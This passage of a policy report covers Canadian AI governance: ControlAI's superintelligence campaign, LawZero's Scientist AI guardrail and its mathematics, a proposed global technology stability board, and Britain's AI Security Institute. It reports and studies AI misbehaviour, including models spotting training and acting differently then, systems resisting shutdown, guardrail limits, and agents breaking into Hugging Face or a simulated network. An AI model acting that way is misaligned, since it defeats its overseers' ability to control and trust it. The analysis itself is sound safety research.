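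Alfour proposes regulating precursors, which inspectors can see or measure. He admits they are a "moving target", because superintelligence gets easier to build as technology improves. Companies already use AI to help develop AI, so a rule against AI research without human oversight would have to specify how much a person must do. A low requirement might not slow anyone down.

Verification is easier for large data centres than for software. Leahy and Alfour told MPs that nuclear inspectors are lucky, in a sense, because uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are hard to hide. Inspectors would have some of the same advantages with data centres, but none with a model that anyone can download. To argue for better controls, one of the two recalled asking an employee of a large technology company whether it could shut down all its servers. The employee said no, because nobody there knew where all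 of them were. The story also suggests that an inspector from another country could miss a lot.

The campaigners reply that countries have reached difficult agreements before. Leahy cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. But industry could switch to substitutes, and no country expected the banned chemicals to decide the balance of military power.

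Hinton made a stronger argument for cooperation. He told senators that countries only pretend to work together on cyberattacks and election interference, because they do both to each other, but that no government wants AI to take over. He expects that any country that learned how to prevent a takeover would tell the others. That would require little sacrifice, though, whereas joining a ban could mean giving up a lead in AI.

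### What the government has done

Set against ControlAI's requests, the government's actions are modest.

| What ControlAI's witnesses asked for | What the government has done |
|---|---|
| Recognise superintelligence as a security threat and an extinction risk | Asked in September whether AI poses an existential risk, Solomon said: "We take all the risks seriously" |
| Negotiate an international ban | Carney proposed an international board to coordinate countries' responses |
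| Keep anyone from building superintelligence in Canada | No law prohibits it |
| Monitor the threat and plan for scenarios | $50 million more for the Canadian AI Safety Institute; a workshop report with scenarios to 2030 |

The government has come closest to meeting the campaign's requests on monitoring, but the workshop report cannot have been a response to Leahy's testimony. It came out in February 2026, two months before he asked senators for scenario planning.

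Miotti claims that ControlAI's work led to the hearings on superintelligence in Parliament. The committees had broader reasons to study AI, since the government was preparing a new national strategy. The ethics committee adopted its motion on September 17, 2025, and the industry committee followed five days later. The ethics committee's motion covers AI in general, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025). ControlAI had probably been active in Canada for only a few months by then, because the nine-month period it cites appears to run into the spring of 2026.

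It is more plausible that the group influenced which witnesses the committees called. The witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Leahy and Alfour, who have all worked for ControlAI or advised it. Their testimony brought superintelligence into studies that might otherwise have focused on jobs, privacy and deepfakes.

The signatures are ControlAI's clearest achievement, because nobody else was collecting them, but they commit the signatories to very little. In Britain an MP introduced the bill ControlAI drafted, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The Canadian campaign has only a statement, and just three of its signatories belong to the party with a majority in the House.

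Even if a government agreed with all 36 supporters, it would need the United States to take part, since most leading developers are American. In September, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI".

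## LawZero and public money for safer AI design

Canada can fund AI safety research without U.S. agreement. On September 16, 2026, the federal government promised $150 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that wants to build a highly capable AI system with no goals of its own. Germany promised LawZero €100 million. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the Canadian government's main advisers on AI.

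### Bengio's roles

Bengio founded Mila and chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which experts from many countries review the risks of advanced AI. He heads the federal government's Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group and sits on the prime minister's AI council. He also joined the advisory board of the British-led Alignment Project, which Canada helps fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

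In 2023 Bengio was the lead signatory of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, but the companies kept training their models. The following spring, he began work on what became LawZero, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

LawZero opened in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million from donors, enough to run for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025)). By July 2026 it employed about 40 people, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year.

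### A system that predicts but has no goals

Developers first train today's leading models to imitate human writing, then reward them for answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both steps can give a model goals that nobody chose. By imitating human writing, a model may pick up people's desire to survive and get their way, and rewards for approval may teach it to flatter or deceive.

Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI would develop theories that explain the data it has seen, then use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It would have no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation, and could only calculate probabilities.

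The training method comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It depends on two rules.

The first is to separate facts from claims. If a website says the Earth is flat, the training data records that the website said so. The system then has to explain why someone wrote this, and must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Similarly, the system would treat a story about a robot that fights to stay switched on as evidence about what people write, and would have no reason to copy the robot.

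The second rule, consequence invariance, is that training must never reward the system for the effects of its answers. For example, if two versions predict equally well but one tends to give answers that lead people to use it more, training must not favour that version.

The system's ideal result is a Bayesian posterior, P(*y* | *x*, *D*), which is the probability that statement *y* is true given the context *x* and all its training data *D*. The system starts with many possible explanations, gives each a probability, and raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each explanation fits the data. Its estimates should also be calibrated, so that about one in five of the events it rates at 20 per cent happen. The estimates could still be wrong if the data were poor.

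### How it would block an action

LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The guardrail would estimate the harm an AI agent's next action might do and stop the action if the estimate was too high.

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to free up storage, and the agent proposes deleting an old folder. Scientist AI estimates a 4 per cent chance of permanently losing patient records if the agent deletes the folder, and a 1 per cent chance if it does nothing, since records can be lost in other ways.

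The 2026 paper compares the odds in the two cases, which rise about fourfold, from 1:99 to 1:24. If the hospital has set the limit at a doubling, the guardrail blocks the deletion and the agent falls back on a safer option, such as asking an employee. If the agent then proposes copying the folder first, and the estimated risk falls to 1.5 per cent, the odds are only about one and a half times those of doing nothing, so the guardrail allows the plan.

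Comparing an action with inaction makes the test sensitive to rare disasters. An action that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to ten in a million would fail the test, but would pass a rule that blocked only risks above 1 per cent. The comparison also relies on inaction being safe, which it may not be for an agent that runs a power grid.

Risk that builds up over many small steps is a bigger problem. If ten actions each multiplied the odds of harm by 1.5, every one would pass the hospital's test, but together they would multiply the odds by nearly 58. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the agent a total risk budget for all its actions, but they leave the details to future work.

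### What LawZero has shown so far

The 2026 paper contains a mathematical argument and no experiments. LawZero has not yet published figures on how often a working Scientist AI would miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one.

LawZero lists an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, either switching some of them off or adding random noise. They then asked the model, in a multiple-choice question, which sentence it had been processing when the disturbance occurred. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

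Developers have used the first kind in training and sometimes use the second after deployment, so a model that can tell them apart might detect when it is being trained and could behave better then than it does later. The result supports Bengio's worry about current models but does not test his alternative.

The mathematical argument concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" here means that using the predictor, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit. The main theorem is short:

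P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If untrained, randomly generated predictors were sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and each user's conversations contain 100 critical moments. For this to happen, the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the dangerous direction. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

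The errors might well not be independent. A predictor that underestimated how slowly emotional dependence develops could get most of the 10,000 moments wrong for the same reason. The theorem does not assume independence, but the minuscule figure means little without it. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly. The paper suggests searching many trained predictors for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

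The theorem also measures danger by the ideal predictor's own estimates. If the training data contained nothing about some hazard, even the ideal predictor could miss it and would still count as safe under the theorem.

### Doubts about the design

A system could come to treat accurate prediction as a goal, and might then resist being switched off or try to make the world more predictable so that its forecasts came true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system would keep no memory from one question to the next, and that training would never reward it for either behavior. They concede that it might still hold beliefs it could not put into words, and that an inspector would have trouble finding them.

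Commercial success could also undermine the second training rule. If LawZero kept the versions customers liked and dropped the rest, it would be selecting predictors by the effects of their answers, which the rule forbids. To follow the rule, a lab that sells its predictor would need to choose between versions using only fixed data, even if customers complained.

It is also unclear whether a predictor can compete with agents, because many customers want software that completes tasks such as fixing a program or booking a flight. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promises a tool that suggests hypotheses to researchers and says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but accurate forecasts alone do not complete such tasks.

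Using Scientist AI as a guardrail avoids that contest but creates another difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) notes that Bengio and colleagues themselves say a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If a trustworthy system is that capable and costs about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted one. One answer is that the agent does work the predictor is not built to do, but the customer would still have to pay for both.

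The same paper proves that a filter on users' prompts cannot reliably stop every harmful request to a more powerful model. LawZero intends its guardrail to also examine the actions, responses and history of the system it monitors. That should help, since a disguised request may become obvious once the system starts to carry it out, but the guardrail would still need to be very capable.

Users could also turn the predictor into an agent. A simple program could query it for the action most likely to make money, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not prevent this or cover deliberate misuse. LawZero is itself working on agents built around the predictor, with decisions to act made in separate code that people can inspect. Somebody who obtained a copy of the predictor could leave out the guardrail. Preventing that would take secure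 storage, licence terms or a law, and no Canadian law now deals with it.

### The Canadian and German investment

In December 2025 Solomon and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, agreed to create the Canada–Germany Digital Alliance, which is behind the investment. They wanted companies that could compete globally, and planned a declaration to encourage the sale and use of AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025).

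Canada and Germany signed their joint AI declaration in Munich on February 14, 2026, and launched a wider Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026)). Ottawa also signed a letter of intent to support LawZero that month, though LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted, according to The Logic. The ministers announced the funding at the Montreal conference where they held the alliance's first meeting.

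Safety was only one of their reasons. CityNews reported that Wildberger told the audience the alliance was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. In LawZero's (2026) announcement, Joly spoke of good jobs and Solomon of "sovereign AI capacity".

LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build dedicated computing capacity in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. Germany's share is worth more than $160 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The two promises together therefore slightly exceed the announced maximum of $300 million.

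The announcement gives no payment dates or research milestones, and does not specify who will own LawZero's inventions or whether LawZero must publish its test results. Milestones would be especially useful for an unproven design. The governments could, for example, hold back part of the money until LawZero published how many dangerous actions its guardrail missed.

The announcement also mentions no competition or outside review. Bengio was already advising Ottawa on safety research when it chose to fund his organisation. Nothing public suggests that he advised on his own funding, but a published assessment by independent scientists would help settle the question. LawZero has its own reason to want clear terms. It chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*,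 but two governments are now probably its largest backers.

### How large the investment is

LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). At the spending rate it planned at launch, $300 million would last roughly a decade. The money will probably run out much sooner, because LawZero is growing and computing is its largest expense.

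The promised funding is large for Canadian safety research but modest compared with other federal spending on AI. The computing figures come from Government of Canada (2025), except those for money awarded so far, which come from Government of Canada (2026).

| Federal commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investment in Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion |
| Public supercomputing programme | Up to $705 million |
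| Help with companies' computing costs (AI Compute Access Fund) | Up to $300 million, of which 44 projects had received $66 million by May 2026 |
| LawZero | $150 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, all announced funding | About $102 million |

Canada's share alone would pay for 1,500 of the safety institute's $100,000 Catalyst grants. Small grants would have spread the risk across different ideas, but none could have paid for the computing needed to train a large model. Ottawa instead took a large risk on one design, and the case for doing so depends on whether that design needs to be tested at scale.

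### What Canada could gain

If a guardrail worked, foreign developers could adopt it without a treaty. Foreign use of Canadian research was a weakness of the 2017 strategy, but much of the benefit of a safety method would come from such use.

AI developers would still have to choose to use a guardrail, and a company racing its rivals has a reason to leave it out because it adds cost and sometimes blocks useful work. Insurers might change that, since a company that could not get coverage without a guardrail would have a strong reason to buy one. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. LawZero has mentioned Cohere as a possible partner, but even a successful partnership would do little to control the frontier models that worry Bengio most.

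Research could also make regulation easier. If LawZero published a guardrail with known error rates, Parliament could require companies selling AI agents in Canada to use it or something at least as good. Like AIDA, such a law would not cover models that companies use only internally.

Even if Scientist AI fails, Canada would have more safety researchers and more computing capacity. The safety institute could use both, but the announcement includes no commitment to give it access to either.

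Bengio wants rules as well as research. The day before the announcement, he told the news agency AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and called for worldwide safeguards, according to Estado de Minas' *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026).

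## Canada's proposal for a global technology stability board

In the week that Bengio called for worldwide safeguards, Carney told Bloomberg that countries needed a "technology stability board" to coordinate their response to advanced AI. He modelled the idea on the Financial Stability Board, an international body he used to chair that watches for threats to the financial system. By early December 2026, Canada had signed two international statements that call for some of the work such a board might do, but nobody had set one up.

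### Earlier diplomacy

Canada and France launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 with 13 other founding members, including the United States and the European Union. It brought experts together on practical projects, some run from a centre in Montreal, but it set no rules. In 2024 its members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. That September, Canada and France promised to coordinate again because France would host an AI summit in February 2025 and Canada would lead the G7 that year, according to the Government of Canada (2024).

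At that summit Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But each country decides how to apply the treaty to private companies and can exclude national security. A government could therefore comply without requiring anyone to test a frontier model. The treaty also does not bind Canada until Canada ratifies it.

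Canada's 2025 G7 presidency offered another chance. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the group had agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks AI developers to take 11 voluntary actions on risk, security and sharing information. Companies report their progress in a questionnaire, but nobody checks the answers. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) pointed out that a company could give false answers and still use the code's brand. It called on Canada to persuade its partners to make reporting mandatory and to create a council to review the reports. The leaders' statement on AI from that June's summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, was mostly about helping small businesses and governments adopt the technology.

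Canada also made agreements with individual partners. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (March 2026), ministers said they would explore working together on frontier models designed for safety from the start. Norway became one of Canada's main allies on AI that September.

### From the June summit to the September alarm

At the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris in May 2026, Canada was still promoting AI, quantum technology and economic competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *Canada pushes digital innovation agenda at G7 Digital Ministers’ Meeting* (2026). CP24 (2026) reported that the ministers said little about safety beyond acknowledging "certain risks" and the possibility of misuse.

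Carney warned about dependence on foreign computing at the launch of AI for All, before the June leaders' summit in Évian, France. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed AI among the summit's subjects, along with clean energy and online safety.

Over the summer the discussion shifted to the models themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On August 31 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers that AI-enabled cyberattacks were the most immediate concern for the financial system. He added that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*).

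Two days later, technology ministers from all the G20 countries endorsed non-binding guidelines proposed by the United States. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that the guidelines call on governments to avoid creating new regulators for AI. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) is milder than that and does not mention new regulators. It recommends that governments rely on existing rules where possible, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider the downsides of delay. It also leaves room for "engagement in international discussions".

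The following week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". By the weekend Amodei had called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him.

In his interview with Bloomberg a few days later, Carney said that a board along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would "ultimately" make sense, according to CityNews. Solomon added that the idea had not come "out of thin air" and that no single country was trying to take credit for it. In January 2024, the head of the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, had already suggested that governments cooperate on AI much as financial regulators do, according to Fortune (2024).

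### Three months of statements

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, were preparing an appeal of their own. Støre said he asked Carney to join and Carney accepted within ten minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr. Around then, Carney was also discussing AI rules with French president Emmanuel Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

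The appeal came out on September 21. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which makes three requests:

- companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate their standards, report serious incidents to one another, and help every region get scientific expertise;
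- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

The call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The two sponsors differed on where the institution should sit. Stubb preferred a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up because they were more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

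Solomon called a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety on September 18, and on September 22 he spoke with his G7 counterparts about the board. He said in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that the board would evaluate models before their release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. This is the government's most specific description of the board's work.

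The next day the UN Security Council heard from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and others. Altman and Amodei both called for a global body to set AI standards, and Amodei also proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. When reporters in Ottawa asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to the chatbot bill and the money for LawZero, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Both are domestic measures that don't depend on an international board.

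Macron brought governments and companies together on November 9, in person and by video. Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026). The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting.

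ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Governments, companies and researchers will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models, including for loss of control, building on the work of the international network that includes the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They will share results in a public repository when it is safe to do so and warn one another earlier about serious incidents. Developers will make sure they can shut down their models and will open them to qualified outside experts. Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

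The signatories also agreed to study a new mechanism for international cooperation similar to Carney's board, but they did not commit to creating one. The French announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Carney also raised the subject in Asia, where he held talks with China's president, Xi Jinping. At a summit of Pacific Rim countries on November 18, he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). He cited dangers to the economy, democracy and human dignity, as well as biological threats. China has not publicly committed to the board.

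On December 3, Solomon said the need for the board had become more urgent and that countries should set something up "very quickly". When reporters asked whether it was certain to happen, he replied that Canada was working with its allies, Karadeglija reported.

| Initiative | Who backs it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board | Canada; the European Commission has offered to work with Canada on related tasks | An idea, with no published membership, budget or start date |
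| Norwegian-Finnish appeal | 22 leaders at its launch, including Carney | Published; asks UN members to explore a new institution |
| Paris Call | Six governments and ten companies | Signed; voluntary, with no timetable or penalties |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Proposed on November 30, for agreement in November 2027 |

### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7 created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after a financial crisis in Asia spread to other regions. It began with about a dozen countries. In April 2009, during a much worse crisis, the G20 replaced it with the Financial Stability Board, which included large emerging economies such as China. Carney became chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

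The Financial Stability Board's plenary makes all of the board's decisions, by consensus. It has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, and 14 more from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Most come from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. A secretariat of 40 people in Basel, Switzerland, supports them, and most of its staff are on loan from members. These figures come from the board's *Organisational Structure and Governance*.

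Three committees handle most of the policy work. The first, chaired by Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem, looks for weaknesses in the financial system. If it finds a serious one, the second works out how regulators should respond. The third checks whether members have done what they agreed to do.

The Financial Stability Board is not based on a treaty, and its decisions have no legal force. It says it relies on "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members agree to two kinds of peer review. According to the board's handbook, a thematic review compares how all members have implemented one standard, while a country review examines how well one member has implemented several.

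A standard from Carney's time as chair shows how this works. After the 2008 crisis, governments wanted the largest banks to be able to cover their own losses so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them. In 2015 the board agreed that by 2022 each bank's capital, plus debt whose holders would take losses if the bank failed, had to equal at least 18 per cent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The board could not impose this on any bank, so national regulators wrote it into their own rules. Banks from emerging economies, including China's, got more time.

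### What would carry over to AI

If the British and Japanese safety institutes found that a new model helps people break into hospital networks, an AI board built the same way could compare their evidence and ask whether other models do the same. It could then agree on a test for developers to run before release, and later check which countries had made the test compulsory. Members could start soon because they would not need a treaty, and they would keep control over their own laws. The network of safety institutes already has some of the technical staff the board would need.

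The proposal runs into difficulty when countries have to put the standard into effect. The Financial Stability Board works because, as it writes of its policies, its members "have the authority to carry them out". A central bank or regulator that agrees to a standard in Basel can usually make banks follow it. AI has few such officials. A former G20 negotiator writing in IPS Journal notes that only a few countries have an AI ministry, and that none of those ministries can investigate or penalise companies.

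Solomon could vote for the hospital test, the board's main standard, but no federal law would let him require it before a model's release, and Bill C-34 would not change that. A peer review would find that Canada, which proposed the board, had no authority able to carry out the standard.

Regulators can also demand a bank's records, whereas most safety institutes depend on developers cooperating voluntarily. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model even from Britain's institute, which has more experience than most, according to *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters story published in The Business Times in September.

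AI risk is also harder to measure than bank risk. Regulators argue about how to weigh a bank's assets, but they can express the result as a percentage and compare it across countries. No such figure exists for how likely a model is to deceive its users or escape human control. Regulators also took six years after the Financial Stability Board's creation to agree on the rule on bank losses, and the rule took another seven to take full effect. A test for frontier models developed at that pace would be out of date long before it took full effect.

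Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release, but the Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks. It agrees on standards and leaves inspections to its members. A body that tested models itself would need its own experts, computing capacity and secure access to unreleased systems, and 40 people on loan from governments could not do that work. It would be closer to the IAEA, to which Støre compared the Norwegian-Finnish institution, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors rely on legal agreements with the countries they visit. Carney's model avoids the need for such agreements, so the board could start quickly, but it could not inspect anyone without them.

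Consensus could also let the United States, if it joined, block a standard that its companies disliked. The IPS Journal article suggests borrowing the "consensus minus one" rule from the OECD's anti-bribery work, under which a country cannot veto a report about itself. This would help less with standards than with peer reviews, because a country could still refuse to adopt a standard it opposed.

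### The case against a global body

Trump has called the warnings about AI taking over a hoax, but his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more serious argument to the Security Council. "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," he told it. He said the speed of progress was no reason to hold AI back with new global structures. On this view, an international body would settle too early on rules that countries would then struggle to change. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly urged governments at the G20 meeting to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

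This argument works better against binding rules than against a board that tests models and shares the results, since testing is one of the main ways to understand models. Health or banking regulators can oversee how a model is used in their own fields, as the Carolina Principles recommend, but none is responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone has decided how to use it. Under Huang's advice, governments would also wait for harm to happen, which is sensible for most products but not for one that people might be unable to switch off.

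The administration also objects that other countries want a say over an industry they do not have. According to The Wall Street Journal, the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than develop it. They would lose little if new rules slowed American companies. They have reason to want a say because they would suffer if a model built elsewhere attacked their hospitals or power grids, but that risk does not give Washington a reason to agree.

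Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, said the companies calling for a slowdown were "those at the top of the class", who wanted everyone behind them to slow down so that they could stay first. Mistral, the leading French developer, would be among those left behind.

Lescure criticizes a slowdown, which Carney has not proposed. A common test would not freeze the ranking of companies, though a small developer would find it harder to pay for than OpenAI would. The board could reduce that problem by testing only the most capable models. Mistral and Cohere, which might both suffer from a slowdown, signed the Paris Call, so they apparently see less danger in outside testing than in a slowdown.

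American companies are divided. In July Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to which developers could voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Some officials in the Trump administration liked the idea, but it stalled after Huang, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the president they opposed it. The administration is unlikely to accept an international body soon if it would not accept a voluntary American one.

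Some critics want a broader body than Carney's. The IPS Journal article criticises the Security Council meeting because it ignored jobs and inequality, and because nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke apart from the member countries' representatives. A board that copied the Financial Stability Board's membership would leave out most of the world's countries. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, says that 170 countries took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and wants a trust fund to help poorer countries attend. However, 170 countries would take much longer to agree on a test than 25 would.

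### Britain's Manchester Compact

British prime minister Andy Burnham has also drawn on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. At the UN in September, he recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups that year to agree on principles, which each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On November 30, he named his proposal the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet in November 2027.

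Under the four-part compact, people would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how companies manage those risks, and AI would benefit the public. The British AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Florida in December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

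Burnham's proposed agreement and Carney's proposed organisation could fit together, because the compact would need a body to keep its standards up to date and check whether countries follow them. The Financial Stability Board came out of a G20 summit that Britain hosted. If G20 leaders adopted the compact in Manchester, they could create Carney's board at the same meeting.

Britain has several advantages in this effort. It will chair the G20 for a year, it has a deadline, and its institute has tested more frontier models than Canada's. It also has better relations with Washington. In September, Burnham announced an AI partnership with the US military, the month after Canada walked out of trade talks with the US. The G7 will be less useful to Canada in 2027 because the US takes over its presidency.

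But a G20 agreement needs both the United States and China, and Burnham may have to weaken the text to win their support. British officials have not decided what form the compact will take. One person familiar with the discussions described something close to a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers, according to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Solomon wants a board very quickly, but the Manchester summit is almost a year away.

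### What the board could do without the United States or China

A board without the two countries could still test any model that its developer lets people download, including Chinese ones. It could collect incident reports, warn members about new kinds of attack, and help countries that have no safety institute. Bailey's letter suggests that many governments need this kind of help.

It could also deal directly with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in the Paris Call to let outside experts evaluate their models, although the US government has not signed it. Google and Meta have promised nothing under the call. Such promises may not last, because a company can withdraw them and the US government can limit foreign access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos.

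The members' combined market would give the board more influence than their research would. If the European Union, Canada, Australia and the other countries behind the Norwegian-Finnish appeal all required the same test before a company could sell a model to their citizens, few developers would want to lose those customers by refusing it. One shared test would also cost companies less than 20 different ones. Banks already face similar pressure, because they have to satisfy local regulators wherever they open a branch.

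Like AIDA, a sales rule would miss models that companies use only internally. The board could not inspect a data centre in California or Beijing or order anyone there to stop, so it would fall far short of the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The United States and China may deal with some of these dangers between themselves. The IPS Journal article mentions reports that they are working on an emergency mechanism for AI. If the mechanism worked, it would make the world safer, but middle powers would have no part in it.

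The Financial Stability Forum started without China and added it a decade later, so an AI board could also begin with a small group. But the United States belonged to the forum from the beginning, and American regulators oversaw many of the most important banks. A group without the United States would have to rely on its members' laws to influence American developers, and Canada does not yet have such a law.

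## How Britain, South Korea, Singapore and Australia do it

South Korea has had a general AI law in force since January 22, 2026, and it applies to American developers. Britain, Singapore and Australia have no such law. Britain has put its money into testing models, and Singapore produces voluntary guidance and testing tools for companies. Australia relies mainly on existing laws and set up a safety institute only in 2026.

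### Britain tests models but cannot demand them

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up a team to study frontier models, and it became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and employs its own testers, whereas the Canadian institute spreads its work over three organisations. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion.

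DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for the institute in the 2025–26 financial year, then £60 million a year until 2029–30, to maintain its current work. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over how many years. The industry association techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute, called the increase "a welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*.

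Leading developers let the institute test models before release, but no law requires them to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreement with the institute as voluntary. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute in September 2026.

In a test published on December 1, 2026, the institute used its access to see whether an AI agent could break into a well-protected organisation without human help. Its staff had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, for this purpose. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers did not plant a way in, although they had done so in an easier network that a model first beat in April.

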